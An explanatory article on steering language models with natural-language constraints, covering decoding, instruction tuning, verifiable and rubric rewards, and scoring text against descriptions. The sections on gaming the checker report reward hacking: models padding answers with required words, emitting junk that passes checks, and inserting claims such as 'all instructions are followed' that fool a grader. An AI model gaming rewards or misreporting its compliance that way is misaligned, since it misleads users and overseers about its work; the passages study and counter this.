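# Natural-language descriptions as constraints on text generation: keywords, toxicity and supporting evidence

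## Language models, constraints and descriptions

Controlled text generation aims to make a language model produce text that meets a stated requirement, such as containing certain words, avoiding insults or making only claims that a given document supports. Early systems took the requirement as a code, a word list or a trained classifier. Later ones can take it as an ordinary sentence, such as "be polite".

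### How a language model produces text

A language model predicts the next token of a text from the text so far, which is called the prefix. Tokens are words or pieces of words, though in English most are close to whole words. The model assigns a probability to each token that might follow the prefix. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The model generates text by repeatedly choosing a token, adding it to the prefix and computing the next set of probabilities.

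The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "all" has 0.44 and "the" then has 0.77, the pair has about 0.34. Over a few hundred tokens such products become absurdly small, so researchers add logarithms instead:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the text the model starts from, *y* is the continuation, *y*ₜ is the continuation's token at position *t*, and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is everything in the continuation before that token. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and text is more likely when its log-probability is closer to zero. Log-probabilities also make it easy to include a constraint, because we can add its score to the sum as another term.

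Decoding picks each next token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each of them, and retains the few with the highest total log-probability, since a less probable token now may lead to a more probable text later. Both methods search for probable text, which can still be bad. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, ran a beam search of width 32 on GPT-2 Large, released that year, and got a news story that repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over.

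The alternative is to draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. However, the many improbable tokens together hold a fair amount of probability, and a few bad draws make the text incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling to exclude these tokens. It keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold *p*, rescales those probabilities to sum to one, and samples from the set. With *p* = 0.9 in the example above, it keeps "all", "the" and "your", whose probabilities total 0.92, and drops "that".

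A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. Prompting works because answers are probable continuations of questions. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" and a marker for the answer, "Charles" is a likely token, and after "Charles", "Darwin" is. But a model that has only been trained to continue large amounts of text follows commands unreliably, because a command on a web page may precede almost anything. Developers therefore train the model further on a large collection of instructions paired with suitable responses, a process called instruction tuning. It is the main reason a sentence like "be polite" reliably affects a present-day model.

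### Requirement, description and checker

A constraint is a requirement on a text. Mathematically, it is a function that takes a text and returns a value. A yes-or-no constraint, such as whether the text contains the word "snow", returns 1 or 0. A graded constraint returns a number that measures how well the text meets the requirement. *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) writes every constraint as a function whose higher values mean better satisfaction, and combines them in a weighted sum that can include terms for both fluency and the presence of a keyword.

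The definition assumes a function that nobody has. Suppose the manager of a help desk wants civil replies to customers. She writes "be polite" in the model's prompt, then checks the replies with a toxicity classifier, a program that estimates how rude or disrespectful a text is. The requirement is what she has in mind, the description is the sentence that words it, and the checker is whatever decides whether a text complies. A reply can satisfy one of these and fail another. "I had thought the instructions simple enough for anyone, but I am happy to repeat them" is an insult, but it is polite on its surface and a classifier is unlikely to flag it. "Damn, that sounds awful, let's get it fixed" would please most customers, but it is hardly polite in the strict sense, and the swearing may well raise its toxicity score.

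In *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023) listed politeness and the absence of toxicity as separate constraints on style and drew on different data for each.

A toxicity classifier may not check exactly what a user requires, because most of those used in this research were trained on one collection of labelled comments, the Jigsaw dataset, and so reflect its labellers' idea of what counts as toxic. Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, point out that a user whose idea differs slightly has no way to adjust such a classifier to match. They also note that classifiers are rarely applied to texts like those they were trained on. For instance, sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews are used to grade continuations of news stories.

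Checkers also differ from one another. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, tested three ready-made sentiment classifiers on the same set of Yelp reviews and found accuracies of 95%, 90% and 86%. The least accurate was the one trained on Yelp reviews. They then used all three to judge the output of nine techniques for controlling sentiment. For one technique, the same outputs had a success rate of 91% when the classifiers' results were averaged and 97% when the classifiers voted on each text.

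Even a keyword constraint requires a decision about what counts as containing a word. Take the keywords "run", "team", "field" and "drill", and the sentence "The team is running drills on the field." A program that looks for the exact words finds two of the four, while one that reduces each word to its dictionary form finds all four. Lorandi and Belz averaged two measures of each kind, which is a sensible compromise.

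### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint must hold in every output. A soft constraint only makes compliant outputs more likely. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, put the hard version precisely: if *b*(*y*) is 1 for texts that comply and 0 for the rest, then any text that the system can produce with non-zero probability must have *b*(*y*) = 1. They also define an ideal for such a system, namely the original model's distribution with the non-compliant texts struck out and the others scaled up in proportion:

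$$g(y) \propto a(y)\, b(y)$$

where *a*(*y*) is the probability of the text under the original model.

The simplest example is a ban on the single token "bad". Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, lowers the probability of "bad" but never to zero, so a violation remains possible. Deleting "bad" from the options at every step guarantees compliance but distorts the rest of the text. Suppose the model opens half its texts with A and half with B, and "bad" appears in nine out of ten texts that open with A and in none that open with B. Among the compliant texts, only about 9% open with A. A system that only deletes "bad" still opens half its texts with A, and then has to complete them without the word.

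Drawing whole texts until one passes the check avoids the distortion entirely, but it is slow. If one text in a thousand complies, the system generates about a thousand drafts for each one it returns. Training is not a general solution either. Kim and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, in some cases no ordinary left-to-right model matches the ideal distribution exactly, even though checking a finished text is easy.

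An instruction in a prompt is a soft constraint, however firmly someone words it. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) compares this with ordinary software, where a compiler can reject a program that breaks a declared rule. Plain-language instructions have no such mechanism. "You must never use the word 'bad'" only changes the probabilities of possible outputs, though perhaps drastically.

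The literature also uses "hard" and "soft" in another sense, which causes some confusion. The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls control over content such as structure and vocabulary "hard" and control over attributes such as sentiment and style "soft". *Step-by-Step Mastery* (2025) likewise classes requirements of tone and situation as soft constraints. These labels classify constraints by subject matter, which need not match the strength of the guarantee. By strength of guarantee, a keyword requirement is soft if the system only makes the keywords more likely, and a toxicity requirement is hard if the system discards every text above a threshold score. Even then, the system guarantees only a low score from one particular classifier, which does not ensure that the text is civil.

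### From control codes to sentences

Earlier methods either fixed the set of constraints in advance or required extra work for each new one. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on texts that each began with a control code naming their source or type. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a scream in it under the horror code, and a satisfied customer's review with a rating of 4.0 under the reviews code. There were about fifty codes, and adding one required more training. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, left the language model unchanged and attached a small steering component, either a list of words typical of a topic or a tiny classifier trained on labelled examples. At each step, the method shifts the model's internal activations in the direction that improves the component's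 score. A word list needs no training, but it suits only topics with a recognisable vocabulary and cannot express a constraint such as "do not be condescending". GeDi compares the next-token probabilities under a code for the wanted attribute with those under a code for its opposite, and DExperts makes the same comparison between two small models, one trained on desirable text and the other on undesirable text. Both need labelled examples of each kind.

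Describing a constraint in a sentence avoids most of the work of labelling examples and training on them. Someone who wants text that a five-year-old can understand, one of Ashok and Póczos's examples, can write exactly that without first collecting a few thousand labelled texts. Zhou and colleagues make the same argument for InstructCTG, their system that learns from constraints worded as instructions. They say it can take on a new constraint once someone describes it. This still depends on earlier work by the model's developers, whose general training links the word "polite" to polite text. A description can draw only on what that training supplied, so a private or unusual sense of "polite" still has to be spelled out.

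### Three constraints in words

In *Unlocking Anticipatory Text Generation*, Tu, Yavuz and colleagues (2023) applied one method to three very different constraints, each given to the system as text. The examples are useful because the description relates to the requirement differently in each.

| Requirement | Description | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| A fluent sentence that uses four given words | "This will be a sentence with these concepts: run team field drill" | A program that counts how many of the words appear |
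| A continuation that is not toxic | "This will be a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" | Perspective API, an online service that scores toxicity |
| An answer that a source supports | The retrieved document itself | A search for known correct answers, or a test of whether the output implies known correct claims |

The keyword description states what the text should be, while the toxicity description states what to avoid, so the system has to steer away from text that closely matches it. In the last row, a document found by a search takes the place of the description, on the assumption that an answer that fits the document well will also agree with it. The checker in that row is looser than the requirement too because, as Tu and colleagues acknowledge, an answer can contain every known correct claim and still add an invented one.

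### How a description enters generation

The simplest way to use a description is to put it in the prompt as an instruction. The model then conditions its next-token probabilities on the description, and decoding runs as usual. *From Instruction to Output* (2026), a survey of prompting, calls the prompt a "control lever" for adjusting style and content without extensive fine-tuning.

A description can also be something to score against. A language model can judge a text as well as write one, and Jurafsky and Martin show how with the unfinished line "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:". If "positive" is a likelier next token than "negative", the model has in effect classified the sentence, with no classifier trained for the purpose. Other questions about other texts work in the same way, with varying reliability. The result is a satisfaction score, *R*, which estimates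 how well a finished or unfinished text meets the description *C*. Guided decoding, meaning decoding that adjusts the model's preferences to favour compliant text, can then look for continuations with a high value of

$$\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda R(y, C)$$

The guidance weight λ sets how much the constraint counts relative to the model's own probabilities. At zero the description has no effect, and at very large values the system will select clumsy text if it scores better on the constraint.

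The remaining way to use a description is to run the model on the same prefix with and without it and compare the two sets of probabilities. Suppose that "idiot" has a probability of 0.02 as the next word, but 0.10 when the prompt includes a description of a rude comment. The fivefold rise indicates that the word is typical of rude comments, so decoding can lower its probability in the real text, while leaving alone a word like "the", whose probability hardly changes. GeDi and DExperts get this contrast from trained codes and trained models, while self-debiasing gets it from a written description of the unwanted text.

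## Giving the description to the model as an instruction

A model follows a description in its prompt only as well as it has been trained to. Developers have tried several ways of training models to do this, and the results depend heavily on what they used to judge whether a text matched the description.

### Training on text that already complies

Training a model to follow descriptions takes a great many pairs of a description and a text that meets it. Paying people to write millions of these pairs would be expensive, so for InstructCTG, Zhou and colleagues took sentences from a large web crawl, identified the constraints each sentence already met, and then wrote an instruction that could have produced it.

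One example sentence reads "The information was forwarded to Simpson's prosecutors, but it was ignored." A part-of-speech tagger identifies the nouns and verbs. The system samples some of them as keywords and reduces them to dictionary form, here "Simpson", "ignore", "information" and "prosecutor". A language model then proposes alternatives to these words. "Overlook" could replace "ignore", so the requirement becomes "ignore or overlook". "Message", presumably a substitute for "information", becomes a word to leave out. Finally, a template turns these requirements into an instruction to write something with the keywords but without "message". The ban is a useful exercise because the model might well have used "message" otherwise.

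For other constraints, a word count gives the length and a parser gives the grammatical structure. For sentiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled Amazon reviews, ran it on web sentences, and kept those it labelled positive or negative with high confidence. They handled style in much the same way. They made a million pairs for each of five families of constraint (keywords, syntax, content, style and length) and another million that joined several constraints with "and". They then fine-tuned T0-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model already instruction-tuned on other language tasks. Half of the training prompts also included five worked examples of the constraint.

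To test the model on new constraints, the researchers left political slant, humour and politeness out of training and described them only afterwards. The success rate was 83.4% for political slant, the one unseen constraint on content, and 87.3% for the two on style. When they trained the same system on constraints not put into words, these rates fell to 67.7% and 65.1%. For constraints seen in training, the same change lowered the success rate by only two to five points. This makes sense, since a model can learn what almost any code means from a million examples. For a new constraint, it relies on what it learned about words like "humorous" in its general training, and a sentence helps it use that knowledge better than a bare label does.

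The test used only three held-out constraints, and its prompts included five worked examples as well as the description. Without the examples, the success rate was 79.8% on content and 83.1% on style, so the description accounted for most of the success.

InstructCTG dates from 2023. Soon afterward, general instruction tuning on all sorts of requests gave ordinary chat models much the same ability, and Ashok and Póczos built a set of test tasks, ConGenBench, to compare prompting such models with guided decoding. According to *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), developers at first trained models to imitate good answers or to please human raters. More recently, they have used the programs that check compliance to supply the reward in training.

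### Rewarding compliance

Imitation shows a model compliant answers but gives it no feedback on its own failures. Reinforcement learning provides that feedback by having a checker score several of the model's answers to the same prompt, then making the higher-scoring ones more probable. *VerIF* (2025) found that two models trained by imitation did over 20% better on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following, when they had 64 attempts at each prompt and only one had to succeed. This gave reason to expect reinforcement learning to work, because the models could often produce a compliant answer already and training only had to make them do so usually.

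IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 kinds of constraint, such as a minimum length or a required keyword, all of which short Python functions can check. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that models had become good at these 25 kinds specifically. They wrote a test called IFBench with 58 new kinds, including one that requires a response to contain two statements for every question. Leading models of the time, many of which did well on IFEval, scored below 50% on IFBench. Anyone can describe a new constraint in a sentence, but a model may still be much worse at following it than at following the ones it has practised.

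Pyatkin and colleagues then used such functions as the reward. With a single weight for each constraint, the reward for an answer *y* is

$$r(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i(y)$$

where *v*ᵢ(*y*) is 1 if the answer passes check *i* and 0 if it fails, and *w*ᵢ is that constraint's weight. They trained a version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on prompts with several constraints each. Its score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, whose constraints were not in the training data. So practice with a wide range of constraints does carry over to new ones.

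Python functions cannot check most of what people ask for, but a language model can grade the answer against a list of written criteria, called a rubric. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick this way. For one request about hiking trails, the criteria include recommending five to eight hikes in the Ozarks and listing the quickest hike first. The wording of a requirement therefore affects both the model, which uses it as an instruction, and the grader, which uses it as a criterion.

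The grader was also trained, because Llama 4 Maverick's own verdicts agreed poorly with those of human experts. Fine-tuning on human verdicts raised its F1 score from 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An answer earned a reward of 1 if the grader passed it on every criterion and 0 otherwise. After training with this reward, the share of test prompts on which the model met all the criteria rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. A model rewarded for the fraction of criteria met reached only 53.6%, but the test counts only complete passes and so favours a model trained for exactly that.

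Developers also grade answers against general principles that apply to every request. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the use of criteria as rewards to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from the company Anthropic that trains a model with a fixed set of written principles, called a constitution. In a recent example, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a model first answered questions with a constitution in its prompt. It was then trained on those answers without the constitution in the prompt, so that it would learn to act as if the constitution were there. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each new answer against the constitution and supplied the reward. *Thomson* (2026), a model developer's report, first turns the constitution into policies on particular contentious issues, then grades answers against those policies.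 In both cases the description shapes the model during training and need not appear in the user's prompt.

### Gaming the checker

The reward that Pyatkin and colleagues used does not measure whether a response, apart from meeting the constraint, does what the user asked. If someone asks for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, the program checks for repeated words but not whether the response is a tiramisu recipe. Training on such a reward can produce reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

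In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the task was to find the price cut that would maximise a flower shop's profit. The answer had to include at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, and the words "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview". The trained model just repeated those five words in bold. It also became less helpful in general, and its score on AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers to everyday requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues tried adding a second model to score overall quality, with a bonus for compliant answers above a threshold and a penalty for those below it. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score dropped back to 30, losing about three-quarters of its gain.

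Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured the damage more systematically. They checked the constraints with programs and had a language model rate how well each response answered the rest of the request, on a scale from 1 to 10. They trained small models in five configurations, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using the constraint checks as the only task reward. On average, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

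Much larger models give similar answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 for quality on one request. When Yoon and colleagues added that the response must include exactly five numbers, it returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which got full marks from the program but 2.00 for quality. They also compared three pairs of publicly released OLMo 3 models from before and after reinforcement learning that included checkable constraints. In every pair, the later model satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers.

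Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since a summary will not be very good if each word must begin with the next letter of the alphabet. But the constraints themselves cannot explain all of the loss. Yoon and colleagues looked separately at prompts where the small models satisfied the constraints both before and after training. Quality fell by 1.26 points even on these prompts, although the earlier answers showed that the same model could comply and answer better.

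They explain the problem with Bayes' rule. If *x* is the request, *c* the constraints and *y* the response, then the best response maximises

$$\log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

The left-hand term measures compliance, and the right-hand term measures how natural the response is as an answer to the request alone. Guided decoding balances the two with its weight λ. A checker's reward measures only compliance. Reinforcement learning usually adds a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which partly controls naturalness, but imprecisely. When Yoon and colleagues made the penalty strong enough to preserve quality in their smallest model, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00.

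Rewarding the missing term directly does not fix the problem. Repetitive text is highly predictable, as Holtzman and colleagues had shown with beam search, so the smallest model learned to repeat itself. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

Their own method, CALIF, rewards likelihood only within a band. Before training, the model answers each request once with the constraints and once without them. CALIF then computes each answer's per-token probability given the request alone. The constrained answer usually sets the lower end of the band and the unconstrained one the upper end. During training, a response inside the band gets a small bonus if the checker gave it any reward. A response below the band keeps only the checker's reward, and one above the band gets no reward at all, because text more predictable than a normal answer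 is probably repetitive.

With CALIF, constraint satisfaction rose to 34.64 on average and quality held at 4.59. Compliance rose less than half as much as with the plain checker reward, though some of that larger gain came from useless answers like "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". On three tests that use rubrics, CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the checker alone did so in 14. However, the method assumes that the original model already answers the request well. If it doesn't, the band mostly keeps the new model close to mediocre answers.

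LIFT treats the task itself as one of the constraints. Goldstein and colleagues ask a model to write a document on a given topic, usually from an outline, with constraints on individual sections. In an example about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section must trace the tournament's origins, explain its importance, be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. The German word is "Turnier", but the system doesn't check whether a task's constraints are compatible. Programs check the language and the word count, and a language model judges the content. Following the outline earns 10% of the score and meeting the other constraints earns 90%, so a response with the right formatting but no substance scores very low.

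Goldstein and colleagues tested this as a training method by training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on either their own tasks (LIFT-Train) or IFTrain, the checkable constraints from Pyatkin and colleagues. Scores in the table are out of 100.

| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
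| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each kind of training mainly improves scores on the tests that resemble it. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench resemble neither kind, and the differences on them are too small to conclude much. The answers themselves are better evidence. Under IFTrain, their median length fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. The reward had already reached its maximum by step 180, when some answers were just the required words. By step 390, some consisted of empty section headings or one phrase repeated at length. Answers did not deteriorate this way under LIFT-Train, or under a version of it without outlines, whose prompts look much more like IFTrain's. The content requirements are therefore the most likely cause of the difference.

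However, a grading model has its own weaknesses. In He and colleagues' early experiments, the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the grader sometimes scored the answers as if these remarks were true. They added a criterion against self-evaluation and another against answers that break off mid-sentence, which solved the problem in their experiments. Such criteria work for tricks that someone has noticed. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more generally models a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Hacking occurs when training increases the bias, for example by making answers longer because the grader gives longer answers higher scores.

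The criteria may also be at fault. *RubricArmor* (2026) shows that poor answers can earn full reward under rubrics that a language model wrote directly from the request. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked models with both the training grader and a stronger one, and found that they learned to satisfy the training grader without writing better answers. To prevent this, it leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the model never has a fixed list to exploit. Leaving out 30–50% worked best. LIFT also relies on a grader, whose F1 score against human verdicts is 0.73. Some of the 40-point gain on LIFT-Bench may therefore reflect the grader's biases, since the same model graded both the training and the test.

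### Whether equivalent wordings have equivalent effects

Using a description as an instruction assumes that a model will respond to a requirement the same way however it is phrased. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested this with 100 short questions, each to be answered in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They changed only the wording of the limit and counted the words with the same program each time. The table gives the share of answers with exactly the right length, averaged over eleven models and three attempts per question.

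| Wording | Correct length |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.5% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words" | 40.8% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words" | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 28.9% |

A model told to answer in "exactly eight words" is far more likely to do so than one told to avoid any number other than eight. The "avoid" wording also raised the average error from 0.7 words to 3. Negation alone doesn't seem to explain this. It does mislead models in other settings, but the double negative at the top of the table did as well as the plain instruction. Further tests on nine of the models suggest that sentence construction matters more generally. The plain instruction succeeded 54.9% of the time, while "The total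 number of words in your answer should be exactly N" succeeded only 36.7% of the time. That sentence is also positive, but it is longer and puts the number at the end. The worst "avoid" wording scored only three points lower than that.

Ambiguity does not explain the results either. All five human annotators took "Your answer should have no length other than N words" to require exactly N words, yet this wording lowered compliance by 12.2 points. Wording can also change which model ranks first. With "Use no word count except N", Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth, and 24.1% of the model pairs that had a clear order swapped places.

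The effect also appears with constraints other than length. When Zhan and colleagues asked for a keyword exactly once, six models complied 77.4% of the time with a positive wording and 44.3% with an "avoid" wording. Most of the extra failures left the keyword out altogether, as if the instruction had banned it. With a looser requirement of 8 to 12 words, the gap was smaller, at 89.4% against 80.6%. No single phrasing is safest for every constraint. For answers in JSON, a format for structured data, the "avoid" wording did best, at 20.6% against 13.1%.

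These tests are demanding because the program counted headings and any introductory phrase as part of the answer, and GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning turned off, which probably makes counting harder. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that rewording does less harm with more ordinary requests. They wrote nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three reworded the prompt, three added an unrelated but compatible requirement, and three changed a detail, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model got credit for a set only if it passed the original prompt and all nine variants.

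On this measure GPT-5, the best of 46 models, scored 78.4%, down from 95.9% on the original prompts alone. The worst, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%, a relative drop of 61.8%. These drops are less alarming than they look because a model has to pass all ten prompts. A model with an independent 97.6% chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten only 78.4% of the time.

GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases, compared with 88.7% when a detail changed and 86.5% when a requirement was added. Most of the other models also did best on rewordings. Dong and colleagues' rewordings were ones a user might naturally write, while some of Zhan and colleagues' were contorted. An exact word count also leaves no margin for error. Users can probably phrase a request for "at least 400 words" however they like, but a request for exactly eight words is better stated plainly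 and early in the sentence.

When a program can check the result, drawing several answers and keeping one that passes is more dependable than looking for the perfect phrasing. Dong and colleagues found that the small Qwen3-4B did better with three attempts at each prompt than Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model in their study, did with one.

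## Scoring unfinished text against the description

Guided decoding compares the text with the description while the model is still writing, whereas with a description given only as an instruction in the prompt, no comparison happens until the text is complete. Guided decoding therefore needs a score for how well a fragment such as "I drive my car during the" satisfies the description. Tu and colleagues base this score on the probability an ordinary language model gives the description when it comes straight after the fragment.

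### The score and the search

Prompting puts the description before the text, and this method puts it after. To score "The team is running drills on the field", Tu and colleagues follow it with a separator and then with "This will be a sentence with these concepts: run team field drill". The model does not have to write any of this. It only supplies a probability for each token of the description, and the score is the average of their logarithms:

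$$R(y, C) = \frac{\log p(C \mid y)}{|C|}$$

Here *y* is the text, *C* is the description and |*C*| is the number of tokens in *C*. The formula leaves out the separator, which is the token that normally marks the end of a text. As with any log-probability, a value closer to zero means a better fit. Dividing by |*C*| keeps a long description from scoring far lower than a short one merely because it has more tokens.

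There is also a yes/no version. A prompt shows the model the text and asks whether it meets the constraint, and the score compares the probabilities of the two answers:

$$R(y, C) = \log \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

With either score, the aim is to find the text *y* that maximises log *p*(*y* | *x*) + λ*R*(*y*, *C*), where *x* is the prompt. There are too many possible texts to try them all, so Tu and colleagues use a form of beam search that keeps *k* partial texts. At each step, the search takes the 2*k* most probable extensions, computes *R* for each, and keeps the *k* with the best combined score. When every text has ended or reached the maximum length, the search returns the best one.

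The description can therefore only promote tokens that already have a fairly high probability under the model. That might be too restrictive for keywords, so the search adds the keywords' own tokens to the candidates at every step. For toxicity, Tu and colleagues sample instead of searching, and use the score to adjust the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens.

Their example is a sentence that must contain "car", "drive" and "snow". After "I drive my car during the", "summer" is the more likely next word, but "winter" makes a later mention of snow more plausible. The numbers below are invented and leave out the log-probability of the opening, which is the same for both words.

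| Next word | Log-probability | *R* | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 0.7 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| summer | −0.5 | −3.0 | −2.0 | −2.6 | −3.5 |
| winter | −1.2 | −2.0 | −2.2 | −2.6 | −3.2 |

The model gives "summer" about twice the probability of "winter", a lead of 0.7 in log probability, while "winter" leads by 1.0 on the constraint. The two words tie when λ is 0.7, with "summer" scoring higher below that value and "winter" above it. Tu and colleagues chose λ by trying several values on a small set of examples. With the chosen values, the method improved on ordinary decoding for all three of their constraints.

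### Where the formula comes from

Tu and colleagues justify the score with Bayes' rule, starting from the prompt. For a single token, the rule gives

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) = p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \cdot \frac{p(x \mid y_{\le t})}{p(x \mid y_{<t})}$$

so a token is probable given the prompt if it is probable anyway, or if it makes the prompt a better match for the text. They then drop the denominator. This does no harm when choosing a token to follow one particular prefix, because the denominator is the same for every candidate. But they go on to add up the steps to get a score for the whole text, and there the denominators matter, since each one cancels the numerator of the step before. With the denominators in place, the sum is

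$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(y) + \log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x)$$

and the match with the prompt counts once. Without them it counts once per token. A sentence of 20 tokens would have its constraint counted 20 times, and 19 of those counts would be based on fragments.

The search adds *R* only for the current prefix and discards the value for the previous one, instead of using this sum. This makes the algorithm closer to Bayes' rule than its derivation is. The algorithm still differs from Bayes' rule in how it weights log *p*(*C* | *y*). Bayes' rule gives this term a weight of 1, which means setting λ to |*C*|. The keyword description above has twelve words, so λ would have to be at least 12, but Tu and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for keywords.

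Their next step is harder to defend because it does not follow from Bayes' rule. They replace *x* with the description *C* in the term that scores the match, but put *x* back into the term for the model's own probability of the text. If *C* is *x*, which they allow, the same information counts twice. Something similar happens in the keyword task, where the prompt already includes an instruction to use the words, and using them also raises the score.

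Yoon and colleagues used a version of Bayes' rule that leads to the same formula with fewer questionable steps. It keeps the prompt and the constraint separate and scores a text by log *p*(*y* | *x*) + log *p*(*C* | *y*, *x*). If compliance depends only on the text and not on the prompt, the last term is just log *p*(*C* | *y*). This assumption is safe for keywords, because the prompt doesn't affect whether a given sentence contains "drill". It is much less safe for toxicity, because "Couldn't agree more" is pleasant after some comments and vile after others. It can also fail for factual answers, since nobody can check "in 1969" against a document without knowing the question.

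Tu and colleagues tune λ by experiment, so the method doesn't depend on its theoretical value and these objections are not serious. The method can still work with a loose derivation as long as *R* is usually higher for text that complies, or will comply, than for text that doesn't.

### Does a likely description mean a compliant text?

The probability of a description given a text may be an unreliable score because language models tend to repeat words that have already appeared. The description "run team field drill" becomes more probable after a text containing those words, perhaps only because the model is copying them. This hardly matters for a keyword constraint, which requires little more than sharing words with the description, but it could be misleading for toxicity. "It is rude and disrespectful to interrupt" shares "rude" and "disrespectful" with the description "This will be a rude,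 disrespectful, or unreasonable comment", so it could score as more toxic than the insult "Nobody asked you, genius", which shares no words with the description.

Tu and colleagues tested whether the score ranks pairs of texts correctly. For keywords, they took sentences from CommonGen, a dataset in which each sentence has to combine a few given concepts, and had ChatGPT continue each one from its first few words. Completions that left out some of the concepts served as the non-compliant texts in the pairs. On these complete sentences, the models gave the compliant text the higher score most of the time. Some much smaller models, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, also did well.

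Models did far worse on the toxicity test in the first version of Tu and colleagues' paper. The test used pairs of continuations of the same prompt that human raters had given different toxicity scores. Many models beat the 50% expected from random guessing, but only a few exceeded 60%, even though Tu and colleagues did not count near-ties as errors. The rule as printed is also backwards, because it gives a model credit when the *less* toxic text gets the higher score for the "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" description. This is probably a slip in the write-up. If it isn't, an accuracy above 50% means that the models ranked more pairs wrongly than rightly. Either way, the score barely separates rude text from civil text.

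For factual support, the pairs came from FEVER and VitaminC, two collections of claims matched with evidence. The evidence served as the description and supported only one claim in each pair. Several models ranked more than 60% of the pairs correctly. On FEVER, however, Meta's first-generation LLaMA models got worse as they got larger, which would be strange if the score measured how well a model understands the evidence.

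Part of the trouble may be that the score measures how well the claim predicts the evidence, when the evidence is supposed to support the claim. A short claim can make only a few words of a paragraph more predictable, and averaging over the whole paragraph dilutes that effect. Suppose a document gives a film's release year as 1994. A claim that says 1995 predicts the director's name, the cast and the plot summary about as well as the correct claim does.

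### Does a prefix reveal how the text will end?

During decoding, the ideal score for a fragment is the probability that the finished text will comply with the description, averaged over the ways the model might finish it. Tu and colleagues instead score the fragment as if it were a complete text, by putting the separator straight after it. "The team is" is therefore scored as a sentence that doesn't mention running, fields or drills, although the rest of the sentence may mention all three.

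This matters less when comparing two fragments of similar length, because both have the same shortfall. But the fragments then differ by only a word or so, and a single word may give little indication of the ending. To test keywords on fragments, Tu and colleagues cut each compliant sentence short and replaced its last remaining word with a random word from the non-compliant sentence. Accuracy was much lower than on complete sentences, though many of the open models stayed above 60%.

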